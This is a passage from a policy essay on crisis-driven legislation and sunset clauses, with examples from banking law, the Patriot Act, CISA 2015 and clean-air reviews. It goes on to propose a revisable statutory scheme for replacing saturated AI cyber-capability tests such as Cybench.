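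This result is weaker than it sounds because a statute counted as crisis-driven only if it fell in one of three short periods. Statutes with that label would have bunched together to some extent even if crises had no effect on Congress.

The second test avoids the problem by including all 25 statutes. Romano used a logit model, which estimates how the odds of an event depend on some condition. The odds that Congress would pass an important banking law were nearly four times as high during or shortly after a crisis as in other years. That figure comes from the dates on her list, which show that Congress passed at least one such law in 10 of the 21 crisis years and in 12 of the other 63.

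### More words after a crisis

Romano then counted words to measure how much regulation each law contained. Restrictive words such as "shall" and "prohibited" appeared 1,220 times in the average crisis-driven statute and 339 times in the average for the other statutes. Words that introduce conditions and exceptions, such as "if" and "unless", appeared 612 and 218 times. Because there were so few laws, Dodd–Frank, which runs to more than 800 pages, probably accounts for a good part of the gap.

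She also checked whether Congress makes up for its ignorance after a crisis by leaving more decisions to agencies. Crisis-driven statutes delegated more on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The same word counts can measure growth in the regulations that agencies write under these laws. In the year after a crisis-driven statute, the number of restrictive words in federal banking regulations grew by 17 percent on average, compared with less than 3 percent after other statutes.

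| Period | Growth in restrictive words per year | Important banking laws passed |
|---|---|---|
| Great Depression and after, 1929–37 | 12.0% | 2 |
| "Long Great Society", 1961–76 | 10.3% | 1 |
| Savings and loan crisis and after, 1984–95 | 2.4% | 6, and 2 more that Romano does not count as crisis-driven |
| Global financial crisis and after, 2007–12 | 10.8% | 2 |

Regulations grew slowly in the savings and loan crisis, even though more institutions failed and Congress passed more laws than in 2007–10. Romano considers several explanations. The failures were concentrated in a few regions, the only recession in the period lasted eight months, and for most of it the president and the majority in Congress came from different parties. She finds none of them fully satisfactory.

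Agencies also added rules almost as fast in the 1960s and 1970s as in the two big crises, although there was no banking crisis and hardly any new banking law. Romano responds that, after allowing for the general upward trend, crises add to regulation and the 1960s and 1970s do not. But she used a straight line for the trend. When a series grows by a steady percentage each year, such a line runs below the real figures at both ends and above them in the middle. The Depression is near one end of her series and the global financial crisis is at the other. When she let the trend curve, the effect of the Depression was no longer statistically significant, though the effects of the other two crises were.

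Some results also depended on whether she measured the change in regulation as a percentage or as a number of words, and she says she cannot explain why.

### What the counts can establish

In comments on the paper at a Hoover Institution conference in February 2024, the economist Francesco Trebbi objected that three crises are too few to establish an empirical law (Trebbi 2024, *Discussion of “Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law”*). A wider definition that includes currency and inflation crises gives twelve episodes covering 32 of the 102 years from 1915 to 2016, or about one year in three. With crises that frequent, it would be hard to tell which one a given statute responded to.

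Trebbi's more damaging point is that word counts cannot distinguish regulation from deregulation, because a law that loosens a rule also uses "if", "unless" and "shall". He and two colleagues had built another measure from companies' spending on employees who handle compliance. Congress loosened the rules on oil and gas drilling in 2005, and President Obama tightened them after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill. Only the spending measure reflected the difference. However, the word count worked well in another of his examples, hospitals after the 2010 health care law. Romano's defence is that earlier research found the two kinds of measure positively correlated, and that the spending data do not go back far enough for her purpose.

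He also questioned her premise about poor information, since a crisis can teach legislators something. Federal deposit insurance is a good example. Members of Congress had proposed some form of it about 150 times in the half-century before 1933, without success. Then thousands of banks failed as frightened depositors withdrew their money, which showed legislators the problem the proposals were meant to solve. Congress adopted an existing proposal during the panic that June, creating the FDIC as a temporary agency. It worked, and only nine insured banks failed in 1934. Congress made the agency permanent in 1935.

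Peter Conti-Brown and Michael Ohlrogge (2022), in *Financial Crises and Legislation*, had already tested whether Congress passes major financial laws only when crises arise. They ranked laws by how often other texts cite them. The pattern held strongly for securities laws, which govern the sale of shares and bonds, but much less well for banking laws. Romano judged their list unsuitable for testing the iron law and used the FDIC's instead.

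The two papers conflict less than this suggests, because they test different claims. Romano wrote in 2014 that the enactment of major financial laws is "invariably crisis driven", but 15 of the 25 banking laws on her own list were not. Her 2024 paper makes the converse claim, that Congress always responds to a financial crisis, and this held in all three crises. Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge make the stronger case about banking law as a whole.

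Individual laws also have more mixed origins than either classification allows. The Federal Reserve Act of 1913 owed a lot to the panic of 1907, but Congress spent six years on it, and the election of 1912 largely decided which version would pass. Congress removed the barrier between commercial and investment banks in 1999, during a boom, after the bank Citicorp had already merged with the insurance group Travelers.

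Nobody in this exchange measured whether crisis laws are worse than others. Trebbi points out that calling a provision unsuitable requires estimating what a suitable one would have achieved, which is hard. Romano partly accepts this, writing that more regulation need not be bad policy and that a country with very large and complicated banks may need complicated rules. This is more modest than her earlier claims about costly policy mistakes. Her case for regular review now depends mostly on the general point that a complex law written in a hurry is more likely to contain errors.

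### Coffee's objection

Columbia law professor John Coffee argued against expiry dates for crisis laws in a 2012 article on the politics of Dodd–Frank. Investors and depositors are numerous, and each has little at stake, so they are hard to organise. A crisis briefly makes them pay attention, and Congress acts. Then they lose interest, while the financial industry goes on lobbying. Coffee therefore expects regulation to rise after a crisis and then decline, a pattern he calls a "regulatory sine curve". If a law also had an expiry date, its opponents could wait for it to lapse instead of working to weaken it.

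Romano replies that the number of restrictive words in banking regulations has risen almost without interruption for a century. The largest dip came in the late 1990s, and the count passed its old peak within three years. But Trebbi's criticism matters most here, because Coffee's claim concerns how strictly the rules bind. Trebbi cites an index by Thomas Philippon and Ariell Reshef that tracks policies such as limits on interest rates and bank branches. The index instead shows tight rules from the 1930s and a long loosening from around 1980.

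Expiry dates also raise a problem of timing. McDonnell (2013), in *Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles*, argues that financial rules should tighten in booms, when banks take on too much risk, and loosen after crashes, when lending needs to recover. Governments tend to do the opposite, though he thinks the long-run average level of regulation has been about right. A law set to expire five or ten years after a crisis would probably come up for renewal in good times, when the danger seems remote.

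Dodd–Frank suggests what might happen if crisis laws expired. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which a bank automatically faces stricter supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review attributed the failure partly to the looser standards it had adopted after the 2018 law. The industry won the 2018 change even though Dodd–Frank had no expiry date, but the change was partial and needed majorities in both chambers. With an expiry date, supporters of Dodd–Frank would have needed those majorities to keep the whole law.

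### Surveillance powers and terrorism insurance

Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some members worried about the new surveillance powers, so Congress set sixteen provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent and gave the other two new expiry dates. One of those two, section 215, let investigators obtain business records with a secret court's approval. Congress renewed it several times with little change.

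In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was using section 215 to collect the phone records of most Americans. In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that the section did not allow this. The section was due to expire at the end of that month, and Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked a quick extension. It lapsed briefly, and on 2 June Congress passed a law that restored it but ended the bulk collection. In March 2020 the remaining temporary powers lapsed after the House and Senate failed to agree on terms.

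The expiry date helped here because supporters of the power needed a new law by a certain day and had to accept limits to get it. But a deadline is of limited use when the relevant information is secret. The renewals before 2013 had changed little because most members of Congress did not know how the NSA was using the section.

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 also followed the September attacks. Insurers had stopped covering terrorism or were charging very high prices for it, and developers struggled to borrow for large buildings. Under the Act, the federal government pays part of insurers' losses after a major attack. Congress meant it to last three years but renewed it in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019, the last time until the end of 2027.

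Two of the four renewals, in 2005 and 2015, left insurers with more of the risk. Suppose an insurer collects $1 billion a year in the types of insurance the Act covers, and an attack costs it $500 million. Under the 2003 terms, it would have paid the first $70 million, or 7 percent of its premiums, and the government would have paid 90 percent of the rest, or $387 million. Today the insurer would pay the first $200 million and the government 80 percent of the rest, or $240 million. These changes are close to what Romano hopes for, revisions that adjust a crisis measure as the market recovers. But the subsidy was supposed to be temporary, and it has lasted 24 years, with insurers, banks and property developers lobbying for each renewal.

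### The lapse of the cyber information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 followed a surge in hacking by foreign states and large data breaches, according to Biometric Update's *Will Congress reaffirm US cyber threat sharing framework before it's too late?* Companies that warn others about an attack may fear lawsuits or antitrust cases. The Act protects them from both if they first remove personal information, and it exempts what they share from disclosure laws. Congress set the Act to expire after ten years.

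A few months before the Act's ten-year term ended, most observers expected Congress to renew it, but the effort stalled (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The Act expired at the start of a government shutdown.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The Act expires |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress renews it until 30 January 2026 |
| 31 January 2026 | It lapses again |
| 3 February 2026 | Congress renews it until 30 September, with effect back to the first expiry |
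| September 2026 | A temporary funding law extends it to 11 December |

Hardly anyone in Congress opposes the Act itself. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Paul, who now chairs the committee responsible for it, will not support a long renewal without an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has proposed a ten-year extension and says Paul has not let any long extension go forward.

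Supporters are trying to extend the Act through the annual defence bill. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that 35 industry groups are pressing Congress for an extension. In July the House passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, but the Senate's bill failed a procedural vote that month (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). Without a new law, the Act will expire for a third time on 11 December.

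The practical damage so far seems small. Michael Daniel, who runs an alliance of companies that share information about attacks, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though the uncertainty may have discouraged other organisations from starting to share. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) notes that companies find it hard to plan when the law may lapse every few months. Congress backdated the February renewal, which helps with past sharing, but a company deciding whether to share during a lapse cannot count on Congress to do so again.

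The expiry date has also failed to bring the Act up to date. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act's definitions do not explicitly cover industrial control systems, such as those that monitor gas pipelines, or mention AI. The short renewals have changed only the expiry date. Daniel wants a medium-term renewal of the current text to give Congress time to rewrite it. The original ten-year term had more or less the same purpose.

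### Who gains when a law expires

The information-sharing law fits Coffee's prediction poorly, because organised industry wanted it but has been unable to get a lasting renewal. Insurers did get a lasting renewal of their law. But neither law is a fair test, since both mainly benefit companies, and Coffee is concerned with laws that restrict them.

The federal ban on certain semi-automatic rifles and on magazines holding more than ten rounds is a better example of Coffee's theory. Congress passed it in 1994 after several mass shootings, and its sponsors accepted a ten-year limit to win votes. Polls in 2004 found that about two-thirds of Americans wanted to keep the ban. The gun lobby opposed renewal, and House leaders never held a vote on it, so the ban expired that September.

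The ban was also badly designed. It identified rifles partly by features such as bayonet mounts, so manufacturers removed the features and sold nearly the same guns. In 2004, government-funded researchers led by Christopher Koper reported that they could not clearly credit the ban with any of the recent fall in gun violence, partly because so many older large magazines were still in circulation. Congress had a deadline and good evidence, and could have repaired the law, but it debated only whether to keep it.

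The history of federal security standards for chemical plants suggests the opposite. Congress authorised the standards in 2006 because it feared that terrorists would attack a plant or steal chemicals for bombs. They imposed costs on more than 3,000 sites, yet the main chemical industry association asked Congress to renew them. They lapsed in July 2023 after Senator Paul objected to a quick vote. Blankfein's remark about the moat may partly explain the association's support, since a company that has already paid for fences and guards has little to gain if its competitors can do without them.

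Individual senators stopped or delayed renewals in several of these cases. Tom Coburn of Oklahoma blocked the renewal of terrorism insurance in December 2014 over an unrelated provision on licensing insurance agents, and the programme lapsed for twelve days. Normally, people who want to change a law have to assemble the votes, but an expiry date shifts that burden to people who want to keep it. Coffee was right that this favours the determined over the inattentive, but the determined include more than organised industry. Anyone with the power to hold up a bill and a demand to attach to it can also use an expiry date.

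Romano's streamlined vote is meant to solve this problem. A guaranteed vote on a fixed date would have kept one committee chair from holding up the information-sharing law. None of the renewals above had such a procedure, so their record is stronger evidence against expiry dates as Congress has used them than against her full proposal. A later Congress could still ignore the procedure, because each chamber can change or waive its own rules. Expiry also works better when the same body can both revise and renew, as TSA could with its pipeline directive when the year ran out.

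### Renewal without revision

Congress can also keep renewing a law without updating its metric. It passed the Voting Rights Act in August 1965, five months after police attacked civil rights marchers in Selma, Alabama. The Act required some states and counties to get federal approval before changing their election rules, a requirement that was meant to last five years. It applied to places that used a literacy test or similar device and where fewer than half of adults had registered or voted in the 1964 presidential election.

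Congress renewed the Voting Rights Act's preclearance requirement in 1970 and 1975, adding figures from the 1968 and 1972 elections to the formula that determined which states were covered. It renewed the requirement again in 1982 and 2006 but left the formula alone. The 2006 renewal was for 25 years and passed the Senate 98 to 0, after hearings that produced a record of more than 15,000 pages. The expiry dates made Congress vote, but keeping the old formula was easier than agreeing on a new one. Updating it would have meant deciding which states to add and which to release, and the bill might well have lost its unanimous support in the Senate. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula by five votes to four because it relied on decades-old data.

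### Lookback reviews

A lookback review is a required assessment of how a rule has worked. The rule stays in force afterward unless somebody acts, so it cannot lapse by accident, but officials can ignore a review more easily than an expiry date.

One law on Romano's own list, the Economic Growth and Regulatory Paperwork Reduction Act of 1996, requires such a review. At least every ten years, banking regulators must go through their regulations, ask the public which ones are outdated or unduly burdensome, and report to Congress. The reviews that ended in 2007 and 2017 led to modest relief, such as a shorter financial report for small banks. They did not replace value-at-risk, although by 2017 it was one of the clearest examples of an outdated requirement. Regulators were already working on replacing it through the Basel Committee, and a report to Congress could not make other countries act.

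The Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires federal agencies to review any rule with a large economic effect on small businesses within ten years of issuing it. GAO has repeatedly found that agencies interpret this duty differently and that some have carried out few reviews. Agencies face little penalty for skipping a review.

States have the longest experience of combining the two methods. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, under which state agencies would close on set dates unless the legislature renewed them after a review. About three dozen states followed within five years. Roughly a third of them later repealed or suspended their laws, because the reviews took up much of legislators' time and closed few important agencies. Texas kept its system and gave it a permanent commission with its own staff, which studies each agency and drafts the renewal bill. Texas legislators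 therefore start from a specific proposal for change, which members of Congress did not have when the weapons ban expired in 2004.

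## Writing an emergency AI requirement that can be changed

When a law is due to expire, lawmakers must renew it or lose all of it, even if only one part is out of date. They can instead write a rule so that officials can replace the part that goes out of date fastest, usually a test or threshold, while the rest stays in force.

### Aim in the statute, method below it

The simplest way to keep the requirement changeable is for Congress to put the duty in a statute and leave the method to a regulation or a technical standard. It did this in section 404 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, so the audit board could replace its first method without a vote in Congress. The Clean Air Act likewise requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits that protect public health but lets it choose the numbers. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) favours a similar arrangement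 for AI, with evaluation standards, reporting duties and reviews in several linked instruments instead of one exhaustive statute.

Officials do not always use this freedom. The guidance on testing drugs for birth defects in two species went 54 years without a substantive revision, although revising it did not require a vote.

Courts may also narrow an agency's power to change a requirement. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. *Legislating for the Future* (Gould and Van Loo, 2025) lists this among several decisions that make it harder for financial regulators to act, and other agencies face the same difficulty. If Congress wants an agency to be able to replace one test with another, it should write that power explicitly into the statute.

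### Wording that states a result

*Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), a conference report from the International Risk Governance Council, gives an example of a rule without performance-based wording. Regulators required manufacturers to put extra metal in cast parts because nobody was sure how strong a casting would be. Engineers now understand casting well, but the extra metal was still compulsory at the time of the conference. If the rule had set the load that a part must bear, manufacturers could have used less metal as their knowledge improved.

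Someone still has to check whether a performance-based requirement has been met. An engineer can test a metal part by putting a load on it, but nobody can observe before release how much damage criminals will do with an AI model. Regulators therefore need an indirect test to enforce a rule that a model must not enable serious cyberattacks, and that test can go out of date even if the rule's wording does not.

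### Automatic triggers

Gould and Van Loo expect Congress to do too little about future risks in normal times, so they want it to use the rare moments after a crisis to pass laws that update themselves. One method is to tie a provision to an event. Lawmakers who disagree about how AI will affect jobs could still agree on what should happen if unemployment passes a certain rate.

Another is a strict default rule that applies if an agency misses a deadline. In the early 1980s the EPA was late with rules on hazardous waste, partly because companies slowed it down with lawsuits. In 1984 Congress set new deadlines. If the EPA missed an early one, companies could bury the waste only under tight conditions, and if it missed the last one, they could not bury untreated waste at all. Delay now hurt the companies that had benefited from it, and Gould and Van Loo report that the EPA then faced fewer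 lawsuits and met its deadlines.

A trigger can also be too weak to work. After the 2008 crisis, Congress wanted banks to hold more capital in booms and less in slumps, but it wrote only that regulators "shall seek to" arrange this. The adjustment never became automatic, and Gould and Van Loo would have preferred a formula.

Formulas can also fail, because the people who write them have to guess how fast things will change. Suppose Congress had decided in October 2023 that the threshold of 10²⁶ operations should fall threefold each year to keep up with better algorithms. If algorithms actually improved sixfold each year, the threshold would have been eight times too high by October 2026, and the formula could have missed models it was meant to catch.

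Gould and Van Loo are not very worried by such mistakes. They argue that a trigger that does too little is usually no worse than none, and that Congress can fairly easily loosen a rule that turns out too strict. Their first point seems too optimistic, since a weak trigger may persuade legislators that they have already dealt with the problem. People may also dispute whether the triggering event has happened, so a statute should name the person who decides. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that such disputes have blocked action in climate negotiations and could do the same for AI thresholds.

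### Planned adaptation

An agency may review a rule on schedule and learn nothing because nobody has collected new evidence. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) uses the term "planned adaptation" for programmes that avoid this problem. In these programmes, the government commits in advance to reconsider the rule and systematically gathers evidence for the review.

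Researchers examined 32 American initiatives to review existing rules and found only five in which the agency had both learned something and changed its rules. They excluded more than half because they could not confirm that the agency had carried out the plan, or because it had changed nothing of substance. In others, the agency had done one without the other. The federal road safety agency, for example, published a series of studies of its own rules, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used them to adjust a rule.

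The five programmes covered air pollution limits, air safety, drugs already on sale, human nutrition and animal nutrition. The air pollution programme is the most developed. Since 1977 the law has required the EPA to review each limit every five years. Agency scientists summarise the research, an outside committee checks the summary, and officials then decide whether to change the limit.

The reviews changed what the EPA measured as well as the limit. The agency first measured all airborne dust and soot. When studies linked illness to the smaller particles, it switched in 1987 to those under 10 micrometres across, and in 1997 it added a limit for those under 2.5. Congress gave the EPA more money for particle research than the agency had requested. McCray and colleagues quote estimates that clean air rules accounted for three-quarters of the measured benefits of all federal regulation, and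 particles for 90 percent of that, or about two-thirds of the total.

Even this programme often missed its five-year deadline, and some reviews started only after a lawsuit. Regular reviews also depend heavily on funding. Scientists updated the recommended daily allowances for nutrients about every five years until the nutrition programme lost its core funding in 1995. After that, officials had to find sponsors for each review, and the 2008 review of vitamin D and calcium needed nine government agencies as sponsors.

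No agency in the survey had been keen to set up such a scheme for itself. Congress designed the air reviews, for example. Officials said that they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone reopen old ones, and an agency that reverses a decision can look weak. A law that allows but does not require an AI regulator to review its tests will probably produce few reviews.

The particle limits also show how planned adaptation holds up against an administration that wants a weaker rule. In 2024 the EPA cut the annual limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. Its outside committee had unanimously found the old limit inadequate, and most members favoured a limit between 8 and 10, according to *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026). Under President Trump, the agency asked a federal appeals court to strike down the rule, partly on the grounds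 that its previous leadership had not considered costs. The court unanimously refused in June, according to *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule* (Daly, 2026). The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the Clean Air Act does not let the EPA consider costs when it sets these limits, so the statute's aim probably helped to protect the new limit.

That did not put the new limit into practice. Silva (2026) reports in *EPA violated key soot standard in Clean Air Act, court rules* that the EPA has until early 2027 to implement it and designate the areas with too much pollution.

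### An independent investigator

Air safety also uses planned adaptation, but without a fixed timetable. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and recommends changes, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules.

The NTSB and the FAA were once part of the same department. In 1972 the cargo door of a DC-10 blew off over Ontario, and the NTSB recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor. The FAA did not require them. In 1974 a cargo door failed on another DC-10 near Paris, killing all 346 people on board. Congress made the NTSB independent the next year. FAA staff may help with an investigation but cannot take part in deciding the probable cause. The board has since issued well over 10,000 recommendations, and the authorities have adopted more than 80 percent of them, according to figures that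 McCray and colleagues cite.

An AI regulator would need this separation too, because the cause of an incident may be a test that the regulator approved. But investigating AI incidents would be harder. An air crash is impossible to hide, and investigators can collect the wreckage. When an AI agent breaks into a network, the company that built it usually holds the records and may not have to tell anyone, as California found after the attack on Hugging Face. An AI investigation board would need the power to demand records and a definition of an incident that includes near misses.

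### Drafts prepared before a crisis

Governments could also use quiet periods to write rules they may need in a hurry. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, that countries may agree on AI only after a disaster, and that such agreements work best when they build on existing institutions. Their model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, in which countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration that strongly warm the climate. An American-led draft of the amendment had been ready for years before countries adopted it.

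Chatham House sets three conditions for a useful draft. Countries should settle its scope and main obligations in advance. They should be able to combine its parts to suit the crisis and to amend it later. They should also be able to enforce it through existing bodies.

The second condition matters most, because a draft written before a crisis may be aimed at the wrong crisis. From 2008 to 2020, the British government ranked an influenza pandemic as its top risk. Its preparations did not allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms, which is partly how Covid-19 spread. In the United States, 12 of the 15 scenarios the government used for emergency planning were about terrorism, which distorted the list of tasks it prepared for.

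Mengesha and colleagues suggest planning for what a government must be able to do instead of for the most likely scenario. They collected varied scenarios for four threats, including loss of control over an AI system and AI-assisted cyberattacks, and asked which abilities, such as containing a model already in use, would help in each. In most cases they judged that a government could not develop the ability in time without preparing beforehand. Getting government bodies to act and coordinating with other countries were useful under almost any strategy. This was only a pilot, in which the team did the ratings itself and covered 13 of 65 abilities, rating each at most twice.

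On this reasoning, a draft emergency AI law should specify who can demand a company's records, who can halt a model and for how long, and who reviews that decision. Those questions come up in almost any AI crisis, and the answers do not depend on a particular test.

### A cyber test, rewritten

The devices work best together, as a made-up case shows. Suppose that criminals had used AI to shut down several hospitals in late 2024, and that Congress had responded within weeks with a single sentence:

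"No developer may release an AI model that solves more than half of the tasks in Cybench."

Cybench is a real set of 40 hacking challenges, published in 2024. The clause would have been simple to apply, and for a few months it might have separated the more dangerous models from the rest. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model solved every Cybench task on every attempt, and the company considers the test saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes strong models. The less capable Claude Opus 4.6 also had a perfect score. By the spring of 2026 the clause would have banned the leading models regardless of their safeguards. Companies would have asked for exemptions, and the test could not have shown who deserved one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes a similar confusion, in which near-maximum scores on several tests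 hid how much better Mythos Preview was than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at developing ways to exploit flaws.

An outdated test can stay in use even when no law requires it. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) notes that researchers kept using network intrusion detection data sets for over a decade, although the data sets were obsolete within two years.

The rewritten version keeps the duty and makes Cybench replaceable:

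| Clause | Wording | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Duty | A developer may not release a model that would enable people without expert skills to carry out serious attacks on computer networks, unless its safeguards prevent this. | Statute |
| 2. Test | The developer must run the tests on the Commerce Department's list, and must prove its safeguards if the model exceeds a limit. The first test is Cybench, with a limit of half the tasks. | Department's list |
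| 3. Review | The department reviews each test every six months. It also starts a review if models from three developers solve 90 percent of the tasks, or if investigators find that a model below the limit helped in an attack. | Statute |
| 4. Evidence | An independent panel reports publicly within 45 days on whether the test still identifies dangerous models. Developers must give it their results and full records of how their models solved each task. | Statute |
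| 5. Decision | The department takes comments for 30 days and decides within 120 days of the start of the review. A new test takes effect 30 days after that. | Statute |
| 6. Floor | The old test applies until a new one takes effect. The new one must catch every model in a reference set that the panel has chosen. | Statute, with the set chosen by the panel |
| 7. Default | If the department misses its deadline, government evaluators must examine every new model above the old limit before its release. | Statute |
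| 8. Money | Large developers pay a fee that covers the panel, the evaluators and the writing of new tests. | Statute |

If clause 1 banned only models that help attackers more than existing tools do, each new release would raise the baseline, and the duty would weaken every year without anyone deciding that it should. The clause's wording avoids this.

If the third model passed 90 percent on 10 October, the panel would report by 24 November, and comments could close by 24 December. The department would have to decide by 7 February, and a new test would apply from early March, five months after the review began. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of the hacking tasks AI models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate the tasks would double in length during the review.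 They would be about six times as long after one year and nearly 7,000 times as long after five, so the EPA's review cycle would be far too slow here. A new test would need plenty of tasks that no current model can do.

Replacing the test once would not be enough. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's limited set, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A newer version of Mythos then completed all of the institute's simulated attacks, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a Stanford warning that models now reach top scores within months on evaluations meant to last for years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends a permanent, independent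 body that keeps updating its assessments instead of a fixed set of tests.

This is expensive, which is why clause 8 funds the panel through fees. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains that writing hard tasks takes people who work near the limit of human ability in the field, and such people are scarce. Fees would spare the panel an annual budget fight, as they do for several American bank regulators. The clause doesn't ensure the panel's independence, since many of the best candidates work for the companies or for intelligence agencies.

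Clause 4 requires records as well as scores because a saturated test may still be informative. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that how a model solves easy tasks helps predict how well it will do on harder ones. The panel could therefore use the records while it waits for a new test.

The reference set in clause 6 should consist of models that testers or investigators have shown capable of serious attacks. If the panel instead chose models that had exceeded the limit in the old test, a better test would look worse whenever it disagreed with the old one. New drug assays have the same problem when regulators judge them against animal results.

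### The dispute over revisable rules

Some writers would rather lawmakers wait to pass such a law. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, argue that lawmakers who act quickly usually get the details wrong, and that the mistakes last because companies and compliance staff adapt to them. They cite California's flammability rule for furniture, which in effect became a national standard and put potentially toxic flame retardants in homes. They also cite compute thresholds, which they expected to cover too many models. But the bigger problem has been that capable models fall below the thresholds.

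Dickinson and Frazier prefer the common law, under which courts apply general standards such as reasonable care to each new case, without naming any technique. But courts act after the harm, and a hospital attacked by criminals would have to show which model the criminals had used and what its developer should have done differently. Dickinson and Frazier accept that novel, widespread risks may need narrow, temporary statutes, which should expire unless renewed and take effect only once the agency can enforce them. This last condition gives a rule's opponents a reason to keep the agency short of money, unless the law also sets a default like the one in clause 7.

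In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser reject the choice between acting now and waiting, arguing that waiting also shapes how a technology develops and that a first attempt at regulation need not be the last. Early railway authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at high speed and neglected exploding boilers, but rules can change when people learn more. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser concede that changing rules is hard in practice, since agreement is difficult to reach and institutions favour stability.

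The AI Act also shows why some people distrust revision. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the Act before it was fully in force, and civil society groups feared that pressure from the United States would undo protections they had fought for. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that the power to adapt a rule strengthens governance. That is true only if the officials who use the power want the rule to work, and the EPA's attempt to abandon its own particle limit shows that a new administration may not want that.

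Gould and Van Loo propose a minimum that an agency may raise but not lower. If lawmakers attach this minimum to a particular test, they lock the test in, because the agency cannot drop a bad test without seeming to lower the standard. Clauses 1 and 6 instead attach the minimum to the duty and the reference set, which is safer. Officials who wanted a weaker test would then have to contend with the panel's published report. Since 1983 American courts have also required an agency to give a reasoned explanation when it withdraws a rule, and a judge could compare that explanation with the report. Congress could still repeal the law.

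Companies, by contrast, complain that they cannot plan around a rule that keeps changing. Kenneth Oye, who co-wrote the survey of 32 initiatives, told the conference covered in IRGC's report that firms like predictability and suspect that revisions will only make rules stricter. But according to the report, knowledge will change anyway, so a review on a known date is easier to plan for than a sudden overhaul after the next crisis.

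How much this matters depends on how long the investment lasts. The owner of a power station needs decades to recover its cost, but AI companies replace their leading models within months. Keeping a test fixed for six months and then giving 30 days' notice of a new one would therefore disrupt them much less. Congress could also let a developer finish testing a model under the old test if it started before the change. It should make an exception for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish, because nobody can recall published weights if the new test later shows the model is dangerous.
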